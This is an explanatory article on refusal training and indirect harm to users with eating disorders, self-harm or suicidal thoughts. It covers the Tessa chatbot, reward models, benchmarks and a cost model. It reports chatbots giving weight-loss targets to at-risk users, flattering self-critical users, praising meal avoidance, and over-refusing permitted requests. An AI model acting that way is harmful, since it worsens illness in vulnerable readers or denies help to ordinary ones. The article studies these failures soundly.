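# Refusal training and indirect harm to people at risk of self-harm or eating disorders

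## How models are trained to refuse, and who is at risk

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline requests judged harmful and to answer the rest. A chatbot such as ChatGPT will therefore usually refuse someone who asks outright for a way to injure themselves. Clinicians and AI researchers have questioned whether this training also prevents indirectly harmful answers, which break no content rule but are likely to worsen the reader's condition. People with eating disorders, people who self-harm and people with thoughts of suicide are most at risk from such answers. In an early case, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, withdrew a chatbot called Tessa in May 2023 after the chatbot answered questions about eating disorders with weight-loss advice.

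### The Tessa case

Psychologists built the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, not to treat them. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft et al., 2022) describes a course of eight text conversations for women aged 18 to 30 who worried a good deal about their weight and shape but did not have an eating disorder. The conversations covered topics such as media images, critical comments and comparison with other people. Anyone whose screening questionnaire suggested an eating disorder got a referral instead of a place in the trial. The team wrote Tessa's replies in advance, and the software chose among them.

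Even so, some replies didn't fit what users had written. Over about nine months, 2,409 people sent Tessa 52,129 comments, which the team read in monthly batches. When a user responded to a prompt about things they liked about themselves by listing things they hated, Tessa congratulated them on recognizing their "great qualities". Because a person had written every reply, the team could find the bad ones and rewrite them. It replaced most of the cheerful stock replies with neutral ones, and found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines of comments it reviewed from March 10, 2020 onward, about half of the total.

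*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, a randomized trial from 2021, assigned 700 high-risk women to the scripted course, Tessa, or to a waiting list. After six months, the women who used Tessa had reduced their concerns about weight and shape slightly more than the others (an effect of 0.19 standard deviations), and their odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were about twice as high. Depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups.

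According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass, the company that ran the chatbot Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature in 2022 that used generative AI to compose new replies. Liz Thompson, chief executive of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), said that nobody had told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would never have approved it. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, said the contract covered it.

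Tessa's audience was also changing. In spring 2023 NEDA was closing its telephone helpline, where some 200 volunteers had dealt with nearly 70,000 people in the previous year (Fortune, 2023). NEDA told the volunteers that it would switch to Tessa, though Thompson later said the two decisions were separate. The course was designed for women without an eating disorder, but it was now available to people who had one and might otherwise have called a helpline.

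Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from a long-term eating disorder, tried Tessa that May and asked how it supported people with eating disorders. The reply included resources on "healthy eating habits", and when she asked for more detail, Tessa gave her instructions for losing weight, with numerical targets. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, reproduced the problem. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

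Maxwell made no harmful requests, and the answers she received would not have looked harmful to most people either. They were standard diet advice, which she said might sound "benign to the general listener". A rule for declining dangerous requests would therefore not have applied.

The case doesn't show how a model with thorough refusal training would have replied, because Cass described its new feature only in general terms. The people who published their exchanges were professionals testing the chatbot, and nobody knows how many patients received similar advice. Generative AI also may not have caused all of the problems. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorder charity had complained that Tessa was sorting snacks into healthy and unhealthy. Rauws attributed that reply to the prewritten script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the design team, denied that her team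 wrote it.

Scripted chatbots are still in use. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one that two countries have adopted. But no one can script a reply to everything people ask a general-purpose chatbot, so their developers rely on training instead.

### How refusal training works

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a large amount of text, much of it from the web. At this stage, the model will continue a post from a dieting forum as readily as a recipe, and it has no particular tendency to refuse anything.

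To train a model to refuse, the developer first needs a content policy, a set of written rules on what the model may output. A typical policy on self-harm rules out instructions and encouragement but allows people to talk about their feelings, ask for general information and look for help. Some developers add detail about particular kinds of conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes guides, called taxonomies, that set out the features of sensitive conversations and of good and bad replies to them.

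The developer then writes example conversations in which the assistant refuses requests that the policy forbids, often with a referral to a helpline, and gives useful answers to permitted ones. The developer trains the model to reproduce these replies. OpenAI had clinicians write some of the ideal responses for conversations about mental health.

Examples cannot cover every case, so developers also collect preferences. The model produces two answers to one request, and a person, or another language model working from the policy, chooses the better. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

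1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that judges will choose A about 88% of the time.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model answers many practice requests and the reward model scores each answer. The training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. It also subtracts a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the earlier version of the model, because a model trained on the score alone tends to produce strange text that happens to score well.

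When the policy forbids a request, refusing earns a high reward and complying earns a low one. When the policy allows it, a good answer earns a high reward and a refusal earns a low one. Without the low reward for refusing permitted requests, a model could score well by refusing everything. Even with it, developers struggle with over-refusal, in which a model declines a request it could have answered safely. Maxwell's question to Tessa is a permitted request, so the reward favors a full and relevant answer. A judge comparing two such answers could still give the one with diet advice a lower score, but only if the judge considered who might be reading.

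When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate replies to conversations about suicide, severe mental illness and emotional dependence, they agreed with each other between 71% and 77% of the time. Preferences about such conversations are therefore a noisier training signal than preferences about, say, arithmetic.

Refusal training gives a model a set of tendencies. In its basic form, the trained model responds to a new request much as it learned to respond to similar ones, rather than checking the request against a list. Small changes in wording can therefore alter the response.

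Refusals are also uncommon in conversations about personal problems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching or counseling conversations, typically for safety reasons, such as when a user asked for dangerous weight-loss advice. In the rest, any protection for a vulnerable user had to come from the content of Claude's answers.

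Companies also add controls around the model. A system prompt gives it standing instructions for a particular product. Classifiers, which are usually smaller models, scan messages for signs of danger and can block an answer or show a helpline number. OpenAI has also changed the training itself and now uses safe-completion training, which rewards answers that are helpful and within policy instead of rewarding correct refusals.

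### Eating disorders, self-harm and suicidal thoughts

Psychiatrists distinguish several eating disorders. People with anorexia nervosa restrict what they eat until their weight is dangerously low, and they have an intense fear of gaining weight or a distorted view of their own body. People with bulimia nervosa repeatedly binge, eating a large amount with a sense of having lost control, and then try to avoid gaining weight from it. People with binge-eating disorder also binge but don't regularly try to compensate afterwards. People with avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder eat too little for reasons unrelated to body shape, such as a fear of choking. Another category covers serious illness that doesn't meet one of the standard criteria, including in people who have the other features of anorexia but whose weight looks ordinary.

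Many people have disordered eating that falls short of any diagnosis, such as rigid rules about food, constant dieting or occasional binges. Chan and colleagues cite a prevalence of about 8% for eating disorders among women in Western countries, and a study in which some 23% of college-age women had concerns about weight and shape strong enough to put them at risk. Fewer than 20% of people who develop an eating disorder receive treatment, so many have no diagnosis to mention to a chatbot. Eating disorders are hard to detect even with a questionnaire designed to find them. The one used to screen people for the Tessa trial detects about 90% of anorexia cases but only 55% of cases of one less familiar disorder.

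A person with anorexia may regard restricting food as an achievement and losing weight as a goal, whereas someone with panic attacks generally wants them to stop. Clinicians call symptoms like those of anorexia ego-syntonic, meaning that they fit the person's sense of who they are and what they want. For *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates, including Maxwell and Fitzsimmons-Craft, about the risks of generative AI for people with eating disorders. They describe patients who hide the illness partly out of shame and partly because they want to keep it, and whose goals become more extreme as they approach them. Cheri Levinson, who directs a treatment center for eating disorders and anxiety, said that black-and-white thinking makes it hard to question advice that sounds authoritative. Another psychologist said that people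 with anorexia may take a description of normal eating as a rule to follow.

The interviews recorded the judgments of experts who know the illnesses well, but did not measure how patients respond to chatbots. Those judgments explain why a request for something that would reinforce the illness can sound like an ordinary wish to be healthier, and the person making it may sincerely believe that it is one.

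Self-harm means deliberately injuring oneself. Much of it is non-suicidal, meaning that the person does not want to die and is often looking for relief from unbearable feelings. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan, ranging from a passing wish not to wake up to detailed and persistent thinking. Suicidal intent means intending to act on those thoughts. A history of self-harm raises the risk of suicide. Most people who think about suicide never attempt it, but intent can rise and fall within hours. Someone with passing thoughts may mainly need a chance to talk about them, while someone with intent needs another person's help immediately.

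### How many users are at risk

The main public estimates come from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 how often three kinds of warning sign appeared in ChatGPT conversations. The last column below applies those percentages to the 800 million weekly users the company had announced earlier that month, the total that ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* cites.

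| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows cannot be added together, because one person can show several signs. The first row also uses two definitions. Its share of users counts only people whose conversations contain explicit indicators of planning or intent, while its share of messages also includes ideation and implicit cues. The 1.2 million may therefore exclude people who have suicidal thoughts without a plan, or who only hint at them.

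OpenAI made the estimates by searching real traffic for conversations that matched its taxonomies, and it warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. Because these conversations are rare, even a low false-positive rate can inflate the estimates, as it can in screening for a rare disease. Suppose 15 in every 10,000 users show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the other users. It will flag about 13 or 14 people correctly and 10 by mistake, giving a measured rate of 0.23% instead of 0.15%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the true cases, but it has not published its detector's error rates, so outsiders cannot correct for them.

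The same publication reports that the new model complied with OpenAI's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI picked those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it states that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. ABC7 News nevertheless reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis resources 9% of the time.

More recent publications have not replaced these estimates. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) calls high-risk conversations rare but gives no new rate. In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers. Geo News's account of the report gives figures only for time spent on ChatGPT, which averaged under 15 minutes a day, with fewer than 2% of teenagers using it for more than three hours at a stretch.

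None of the three categories covers eating disorders, though prevalence figures from Chan and colleagues suggest that many users have one. If the women who use ChatGPT resemble women in Western countries generally, about one in twelve has an eating disorder. That is far more than the 0.15% of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning, although the first figure measures an illness and the second measures what people typed in a single week. Many users with an eating disorder will never mention it, and their questions about food will look like everyone else's.

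## What makes an answer indirectly harmful

An answer is indirectly harmful if the request does not look harmful, the answer breaks no content rule, and the answer predictably worsens the state of the person who reads it. Suppose a woman who is relapsing into anorexia asks a chatbot for healthy snack ideas. She gets a sensible list, decides she must never eat anything not on it, and eats less than before.

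Content rules differ between developers, so the same answer can be indirectly harmful under one policy and a violation under another. If a developer forbids its model from giving weight targets to anyone who mentions an eating disorder, an answer containing such targets becomes a violation, though its effect on the reader doesn't change.

### Other ways an answer can do harm

Refusal training targets requests that openly ask for content a rule forbids. Some people ask for the same content but give an innocent reason, so their request looks harmless. An answer that supplies the content still breaks the rule. Winecoff and Klyman distinguish this kind of deliberate misuse from incidental harm, in which an ordinary exchange interacts with a person's illness. Incidental harm can lead to deliberate misuse, because general advice about food may trigger thoughts that prompt a vulnerable user to ask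 for something more extreme.

Indirect harm also doesn't require a medical error. A wrong answer about a drug's side effects is bad for everybody, but diet advice can be accurate and still hurt someone. Fitzsimmons-Craft told Winecoff and Klyman that a chatbot's reply "might not be wrong for a general population" but could still be wrong for people with eating disorders. Brittany Matheson, a psychologist at Stanford's medical school, gave the example of a donut for breakfast, which may be a poor choice for someone with diabetes but the healthiest one available to someone with anorexia.

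A chatbot can also fail people by leaving something out, for example by answering only the practical part of a message in which the user mentions feeling desperate. Such a reply withholds help but may leave the person no worse off, whereas an indirectly harmful answer adds something that reinforces the illness. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its rubric for conversations about eating disorders. When a user asks about disordered behavior, an answer counts as high-risk if it gives practical help with that behavior, and as medium-risk if it gives no such help but ignores the worrying things the user has said. One answer can have both faults, for instance if it offers diet tips to someone who has just described feeling guilty after every meal.

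### The seven categories of Winecoff and Klyman

Winecoff and Klyman observed that existing AI assessments focus on content that openly promotes disordered eating or self-harm, while clinicians worry about subtler influences that add up. They interviewed their 15 experts for 30 to 60 minutes each, sorted the risks they described into seven categories, and sent the draft back to the experts for correction. The last column below applies a typical content policy, which forbids instructions and encouragement for self-harm. That column is not part of their taxonomy.

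| Category | Examples | Can it arise without breaking a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized diet and health advice | Meal plans, exercise statistics, "healthy" weight ranges | Yes, usually |
| Encouraging disordered behaviors | Practical help with clearly harmful practices | Rarely |
| Supporting symptom concealment | Help with hiding the illness from family or doctors | Occasionally |
| Creating thinspiration | Images or text that present thinness or weight loss as an ideal | Often |
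| Reinforcing negative self-beliefs and comparisons | Agreeing with harsh self-judgments, rating a user's looks | Yes, usually |
| Promoting excessive focus on the body | Workouts or relaxation exercises aimed at one body part | Yes, almost always |
| Perpetuating narrow views of eating disorders | Implying that only thin young women become ill | Yes, almost always |

Generalized advice is risky partly because some patients treat it as rules, and because dieting can itself start an eating disorder. Nandini Datta, a clinical instructor at Stanford, said that casual dieting or a sudden change in exercise can escalate quickly in children and adolescents, who may end up severely restricting what they eat and feeling out of control. The advice may also be physically wrong for the reader, since the amount of food a person needs depends on age, activity and health. Chatbots add to the risk when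 they present disputed findings about weight as settled. Aaron Flores, a dietitian, blamed the training data, which he said comes from a world "full of diet culture".

Help with disordered behaviors does harm more directly, by making those behaviors easier to keep up. Datta expected that young people who used AI this way might get sick faster. Most such answers break a rule, but it is hard to separate them clearly from general advice. A clinician can use a patient's tone, history and body language to judge why they are asking about food. If someone asks why they need to eat a certain amount, a chatbot tends to answer the question, while a clinician may decline to debate the number and talk about the person's uncertainty over how to nourish themselves. Savannah Erwin, a postdoctoral fellow who described the clinical approach, said that clinicians avoid arguing logically with an illness that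 isn't logical.

Treatment often begins when a relative or friend notices that something is wrong, so an answer that helps someone hide their illness can delay treatment. A typical policy would forbid such an answer but allow general information written to help families recognize the illness, even though someone could misuse that information to hide it.

Thinspiration is online communities' term for material that inspires people to become thin. Researchers have linked it to negative body image and symptoms of disordered eating. An image generator can supply a new ideal each time a patient lowers their goal weight. It can also give the idealized body the user's hair color, height or ethnicity, which makes it seem more attainable than the body of a model in a magazine. Pictures of fat bodies can have a similar effect on people who fear looking like them. A developer can forbid requests that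 mention thinspiration by name, but much of this material looks like ordinary lifestyle content. For example, in November 2025, Winecoff and Klyman got Le Chat, the French company Mistral's chatbot, to write a celebrity-style account of a day's meals, a popular format on social media.

Negative self-beliefs are even harder to write a rule about because they can come up in a conversation on any topic. Many people with eating disorders are perfectionists, and some feel worthless unless they meet an outside standard, such as good grades or a certain appearance. A chatbot that endorses strict goals or points out small flaws can strengthen that feeling. Language models also tend toward sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, so they may agree when a user describes themselves as a failure. If the user keeps venting and the model keeps matching their mood, the conversation resembles co-rumination,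 in which two people dwell on a problem together and feel worse.

People with eating disorders also tend to notice bodily sensations more than others and to focus on the parts of themselves they dislike. Matheson once had to warn software developers not to mention the stomach, thighs or legs in a relaxation exercise. In another of Winecoff and Klyman's examples, ChatGPT first steered a user toward a broader view of body image but ended by encouraging them to keep thinking about the feature that bothered them. Content policies are unlikely to forbid either such an exercise or such a reply.

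A narrow view of eating disorders harms people by keeping them from recognizing they are ill. Someone with atypical anorexia may restrict food severely without being thin, and a chatbot that associates the illness with thinness may congratulate that person on losing weight. Maxwell said advice of this kind had allowed her to go undiagnosed for 19 years. Fitzsimmons-Craft added that clinicians, too, are far less likely to identify eating disorders in people from underserved groups.

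The categories overlap. An idealized image, for example, is thinspiration and also invites comparison. Winecoff and Klyman chose not to interview patients, partly because talking about such conversations might have upset them, so the taxonomy includes little about how the risks differ between anorexia, bulimia and binge-eating disorder. They also did not measure how often chatbots give these answers.

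### What safety benchmarks count as harm

Developers and buyers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with rules for scoring the answers. If a benchmark leaves out diet advice, a model can give plenty of it and still get a good safety score. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an early and influential benchmark from the organization MLCommons. The benchmark placed eating disorders in its "Suicide & Self-Harm" category, which covered answers that "enable, encourage, or endorse acts of intentional self-harm".

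MLCommons explicitly left out negative body image and disordered eating that causes no serious harm, "such as engaging in 'fad' diets". Winecoff and Klyman summarize this as an exclusion of dieting advice, which is slightly broader than the original wording. They object that dieting and negative body image are well-documented risk factors for eating disorders. The word "intentional" is also a problem, because people with anorexia often don't mean to harm themselves by restricting food. An answer can therefore support the illness without endorsing intentional harm.

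The benchmark did include vulnerable users. Its designers wrote 65 short phrases about acts related to suicide and self-harm, 40 of them for a vulnerable person, and turned the phrases into test questions. But they left out questions whose danger depends on context. Their example was a question about which games teenage boys like, which could come from a parent choosing a present or from a predator. The danger of the woman's question about healthy snacks also depends on context, so the benchmark would have left it out.

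According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the current version, AILuminate, retains the phrase about intentional self-harm, and disordered eating still falls under it. Diet advice could also fall under a newer category, specialized advice, which includes medical matters. An answer violates that category if it gives advice without a disclaimer, so a model can generally avoid a violation by telling the user to consult a professional. Wang and colleagues do not let a disclaimer excuse harmful advice, so the same answer could pass AILuminate and receive the worst grade on their rubric. Winecoff and Klyman give a reason to prefer the stricter approach: people with eating disorders often process information in a biased way and may not interpret a caveat as the developer intended.

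In June 2026, MLCommons still listed version 1.0 of its safety benchmark, with 12 hazard categories. The benchmark tests one message and one reply at a time, and MLCommons limits it to hazards that arise directly from the reply's content. By September 2026, MLCommons' home page, *Better AI for Everyone*, also listed benchmarks for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), AI agents and models that handle images, but none for mental health.

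According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, a psychiatric team from a company that grew out of Stanford's medical school has developed a way to rate the level of suicidal ideation in each test question. MLCommons intends to adopt the method in a future release, which would let graders judge each reply in light of the user's condition. However, a scale of suicidal ideation would not help graders recognize an eating disorder.

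Other developers build on these categories and may narrow them further. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a classifier based on AILuminate whose self-harm category covers only suicide and self-injury. *Opir* (2026) describes another with six labels for eating disorders, but they refer to overt material, such as thinspiration and extreme restriction, so neither classifier's labels would fit a list of healthy snacks.

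### Four hard cases

The snack list is clearly harmful if the user has mentioned her relapse. Wang and colleagues would then grade general diet advice with standard figures as high-risk, because it gives her numbers to fixate on. If she had shown no sign of vulnerability, they would grade the same advice as medium-risk, and they instruct the judge not to assume that a user has an eating disorder. The advice may do her just as much damage when she keeps the relapse to herself, but no one could have predicted that from the conversation.

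Praise for self-control is usually kind, but it is indirectly harmful when what it rewards is recognizably a symptom. Someone who has stuck to a diet prescribed for diabetes may benefit from encouragement, while someone with anorexia who has avoided a dinner with friends may take it as confirmation that the illness is right. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) reports a group of 4,583 simulated chatbot replies, nearly all from anorexia scenarios, that tended to emphasize control over food and celebrate the avoidance of meals or situations. Because the conversations were simulated, they show that models can produce such praise, but not how patients react to it. Tessa's scripted praise had the same problem. Fitzsimmons-Craft recalled that it rewarded some users who had said they appreciated visible signs of being very thin.

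A plain factual answer can be indirectly harmful when the user is in crisis. Suppose a user says they are thinking about suicide and then asks a question that anyone might ask, but whose answer could help them act on those thoughts. MLCommons' 2024 benchmark placed facts about suicide outside its scope, so answering need not break a rule. The answer is still indirectly harmful, because the user has just explained why the fact is dangerous to them. Bentley and colleagues (2026) list direct answers to risky requests among the potentially harmful behaviors that recent studies have found in chatbots. Other facts, such as what happens when someone calls a helpline, may be exactly what the person needs. If the chatbot ignores the mention of suicide and gives an irrelevant but harmless fact, it has seriously failed to help, but that is a different fault from indirect harm.

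Recovery stories are the most difficult of the four. People with eating disorders often compare themselves with others. Clinicians told Winecoff and Klyman that they sometimes avoid using group therapy, especially for adolescents, because patients may compete over "who can be the sickest". A story about someone who was gravely ill can set off the same competition. Yet when social media platforms have removed too much material about eating disorders, people in recovery have said that they lost a sense of community and felt erased. A story that dwells on weights or includes before-and-after pictures is likely to prompt comparison, and a writer can leave those details out. A reader may still compare themselves with the author of a story without such details, and the harm may be real, but it wasn't predictable unless the reader had said that such stories affect them badly.

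### Does the definition cover too much?

One objection to defining harm by an answer's effect is that any text might hurt somebody, so no answer would be safe. A recipe can distress a person with anorexia, and a compliment can leave someone preoccupied with their looks for the rest of the day. A cautious developer might therefore train a model to avoid food, bodies and feelings altogether, and vulnerable users would lose conversations that could help them. Several of Winecoff and Klyman's experts thought that a chatbot might help people recognize early symptoms, or let them think about seeking help before they were ready to tell anyone.

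The word "predictably" answers much of this objection. An unusual reaction to a recipe doesn't make the recipe indirectly harmful, because nobody could have foreseen it. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) gives an example, from its clinical advisers, of the kind of difference a model would have to detect. Staying home because of sadness is fairly ordinary, but staying home as a punishment for eating is a likely symptom.

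A single cue can greatly change what is foreseeable. Suppose that 80 of every 1,000 people who ask for diet tips have an eating disorder, and that half of them mention feeling guilty after eating, compared with 2% of the others. About 58 people will mention guilt, and 40 of them will have an eating disorder, so the cue raises the probability of an eating disorder from 8% to about 69%. The figures for guilt are invented, but any cue that is much more common among people with eating disorders will have a similar effect.

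Harm can also be foreseeable for a group of users even when it isn't for an individual. A model can't identify an ill user from one message with no cues, but its developer knows that many people will send similar messages and that some of them will have an eating disorder. This gives the developer a reason to avoid needless risks, such as adding a weight target that the user never asked for, but doesn't oblige it to treat every user as a patient.

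It seems reasonable to judge a chatbot's answer by what a clinician could have predicted, rather than by what an untrained friend would know. Few people would blame an untrained friend for praising someone who skipped dessert. But a chatbot's developers can consult specialists before release, and a single mistake in training can affect a very large number of conversations.

Clinicians don't always agree, however. Winecoff and Klyman's experts differed over whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than harm. Wang and colleagues compared one clinician's grades with their model judge's, and the two matched in 74% of 628 ratings. That is fairly good agreement, but the clinician saw only the chatbot's replies and not the posts that prompted them, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether two judges would agree on how an answer would affect a particular person.

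The critic's concern also applies in part to the rubric. To earn the lowest risk grade for diet advice, a model must decline to give personal targets and point out that general guidance can be harmful, even if the user has shown no sign of an eating disorder. A healthy person who wants a simple meal plan would get a more guarded answer than they need.

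## Why judging the request misses harm that depends on the reader

Suppose two people send a chatbot the same question about losing weight, and only one of them has an eating disorder. If the chatbot sees nothing but the question, it can't refuse one and answer the other. The argument against relying on refusal training starts from this observation:

1. Refusal training makes the choice between answering and declining depend on the request.
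2. The same request comes both from people at risk and from people who are not.
3. Many people at risk don't say so, and some don't see themselves as ill.
4. A rule about requests must therefore either answer some people it harms or refuse many people it would help.

### Evidence for the premises

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write that refusal training treats safety as a binary decision about the prompt, so the model complies fully with a safe prompt and refuses an unsafe one. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two versions of a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks. Both versions asked for the same information, but one sounded slightly more suspicious. The model fully answered the innocent-sounding version and refused the other.

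A question about healthy snacks rarely sounds suspicious, so a model trained to look for bad intent will answer it. When Wang and colleagues put questions from an online eating disorder forum to three models, only 0.04% of the responses were flat refusals.

Refusal training considers more than the request. The reward model also scores the content of answers, and current models take earlier messages into account. But any model can respond only to the information it receives, so two users who supply identical text, with no other history, will get the same answer apart from random variation. The argument therefore depends on whether people at risk often write the same things as everyone else.

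Christine Peat, who directs a national center for eating disorders, told Winecoff and Klyman that ChatGPT might answer a question about losing weight with standard advice from a public health agency. The trouble, she said, is that "there is no way of knowing who the consumer [is]". *Why Young People With Eating Disorder Symptoms Do Not Seek Help* (Stadler, Moessner and colleagues, 2025) supports her concern, reporting that people with eating disorders often look for help with losing weight, or with related health problems, rather than with the disorder itself.

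Stadler's team analyzed a survey of 9,796 people aged 12 to 25 in German schools. About 13% had substantial symptoms of an eating disorder, and 77.3% of those had never sought help for a mental health problem from a therapist, doctor, teacher or counselor. *Development of transdiagnostic clinical risk prediction models* followed 276 adolescents, mostly born in Australia, who probably had an eating disorder. Only 13.8% had ever seen a health professional about their body image. A year later, about three quarters still had a probable disorder, but the share who had seen a professional about their body image had risen only to 14.9%.

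These figures don't measure disclosure directly, since people can avoid treatment and still tell a chatbot about their disorder. But someone who doesn't suspect that anything is wrong won't think to mention it. In a small interview study, *Informing mHealth and Web-Based Eating Disorder Interventions*, none of the seven people with a diagnosis had identified with it while they were having symptoms. They hadn't thought they were "sick enough". Even after a diagnosis of anorexia, one woman told herself that she was just healthy.

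Suicidal thoughts are easier to recognize in oneself, yet many people keep them secret. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* reports that 48% of adults with suicidal ideation had not told anyone. In *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024) found that about a quarter of 1,074 US adults who had ever had such thoughts had never told anyone. This figure may be lower partly because they asked about a whole lifetime, which gives people longer to confide in someone.

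Both studies asked about telling other people, and telling a chatbot may be easier. *Food Noise & False Safety* suggests that someone who fears judgment may find a chatbot less threatening than a health professional. It also warns that users with eating disorders may hide their condition or give misleading information to stay anonymous. This evidence doesn't show what share of vulnerable users give no sign of their vulnerability in what they write, but the share is unlikely to be small.

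### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people ask a chatbot the same diet question, and 500 of them (5%) are vulnerable. The developer adds a detector that looks for signs of vulnerability in the rest of the conversation. It catches 70% of the vulnerable users and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

The detector flags 350 vulnerable users and 475 ordinary ones. Only 42% of the people it flags are vulnerable, because ordinary users outnumber vulnerable ones 19 to 1. It also misses 150 vulnerable users, who get the usual diet advice.

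If the chatbot refuses everyone the detector flags, it turns away 475 people it could have helped and still harms up to 150 others. A more sensitive detector would miss fewer vulnerable users but would usually flag more ordinary ones. Without a detector, the only choices are to answer all 500 vulnerable users or to refuse all 9,500 ordinary ones.

### When refusing everyone is worth it

Which of those two choices is better depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *H* be the average harm from giving a vulnerable user the ordinary answer, let *C* be the cost of refusing an ordinary user, and let *p* be the share of askers who are vulnerable. Assume for now that refusal costs a vulnerable user nothing. The average cost per person is then *pH* if the chatbot answers everyone and (1 − *p*)*C* if it refuses everyone. Refusing is better when

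*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If the harm is ten times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. At 5%, the best rule of this kind is to answer everyone and accept the harm to vulnerable users, which a developer could do knowingly. Refusing everyone at 5% would be justified only if the harm were more than 19 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal.

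Real prevalence estimates fall on both sides of the 9% threshold. *Influence of Nutrition, Lifestyle Habits, and Socio-Demographic Determinants on Eating Disorder Symptoms*, a survey of Spaniards aged 18 to 30, found that 4.17% had a diagnosed eating disorder. It cites a review in which estimates for young women in Western countries ranged from 5.5% to 17.9%. If a chatbot's users resembled the German students, 13% of whom had substantial symptoms, the same formula would favor refusing every diet question. People who ask about dieting may also be more likely than average to have an eating disorder.

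The ratio of ten is also invented, and someone might choose a much larger one because these illnesses are so dangerous. Anorexia has one of the highest death rates of any mental disorder. But *H* is the average harm from a single answer, and most answers won't change the course of an illness. Refusing also prevents less harm than the formula assumes if the person finds the same advice elsewhere.

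Refusal can also harm a vulnerable user, which the threshold so far ignores. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a mental health professional warned that merely giving a crisis number could make people feel that the AI is "hanging up on them", and *Risk and Refusal* (2026) distinguishes refusing harmful help from refusing to engage with the person. If *R* is the harm that refusal does to a vulnerable user, the threshold rises to *C* / (*C* + *H* − *R*). With *H* at ten times *C* and *R* at five times *C*, it rises from 9% to about 17%. If refusing a vulnerable user does as much harm as answering, no share of vulnerable users is high enough to justify refusal.

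### An answer that is safe for both groups

A chatbot can also give everyone an answer that a vulnerable reader can use safely. An answer about snacks, for example, might suggest a variety of foods and leave out numbers, rankings and any talk of "good" and "bad" foods, and it would still be nearly as useful to most healthy people.

Suppose the careful answer does a tenth as much harm to a vulnerable user as the ordinary answer, and an ordinary user loses a tenth as much from it as from a refusal. The table compares the options for the same 10,000 people. As before, *H* is ten times *C*, vulnerable users lose nothing from a refusal, and harm and loss are measured in units of *C*.

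| Rule | Vulnerable users who get the ordinary answer | Ordinary users refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone as usual | 500 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Refuse only the people flagged | 150 | 475 | 1,975 |
| Give everyone the careful answer | 0 | 0 | 1,450 |

More generally, if the careful answer leaves a vulnerable user worse off by *h* and an ordinary user worse off by *c*, it is better than the ordinary answer when *p* is above *c* / (*c* + *H* − *h*), and better than refusal when *p* is below (*C* − *c*) / (*C* − *c* + *h*). With the numbers above, it is the best of the three whenever between about 1% and 47% of the askers are vulnerable, so the developer doesn't need to know the exact share.

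The result depends on how good the careful answer is, and the usual diet plan with a warning added doesn't count as one. If ordinary users lost more than about 16% as much from the careful answer as from a refusal, for example because it was vague, refusing the flagged users would do less harm overall than giving everyone the careful answer.

*Food Noise & False Safety* includes requests that eating disorder clinicians would consider unsafe to fulfill, however carefully the model answered. Refusing these requests is better, though the model can still talk to the person about what is behind them. Such requests are often explicit enough for refusal training to cover. Careful answers are most useful for ordinary questions, where a refusal would seem absurd to most of the people who ask.

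### Could the model find out who is at risk?

One reply to the argument is that people mention guilt, fear or secrecy in conversation, and a model can pick up on these cues without a formal disclosure. If these cues helped the detector in the example catch 90% of vulnerable users instead of 70%, with the same false alarms, it would miss only 50 of them. The total harm from refusing flagged users would fall from 1,975 to 975, which is less than the harm from giving everyone the careful answer.

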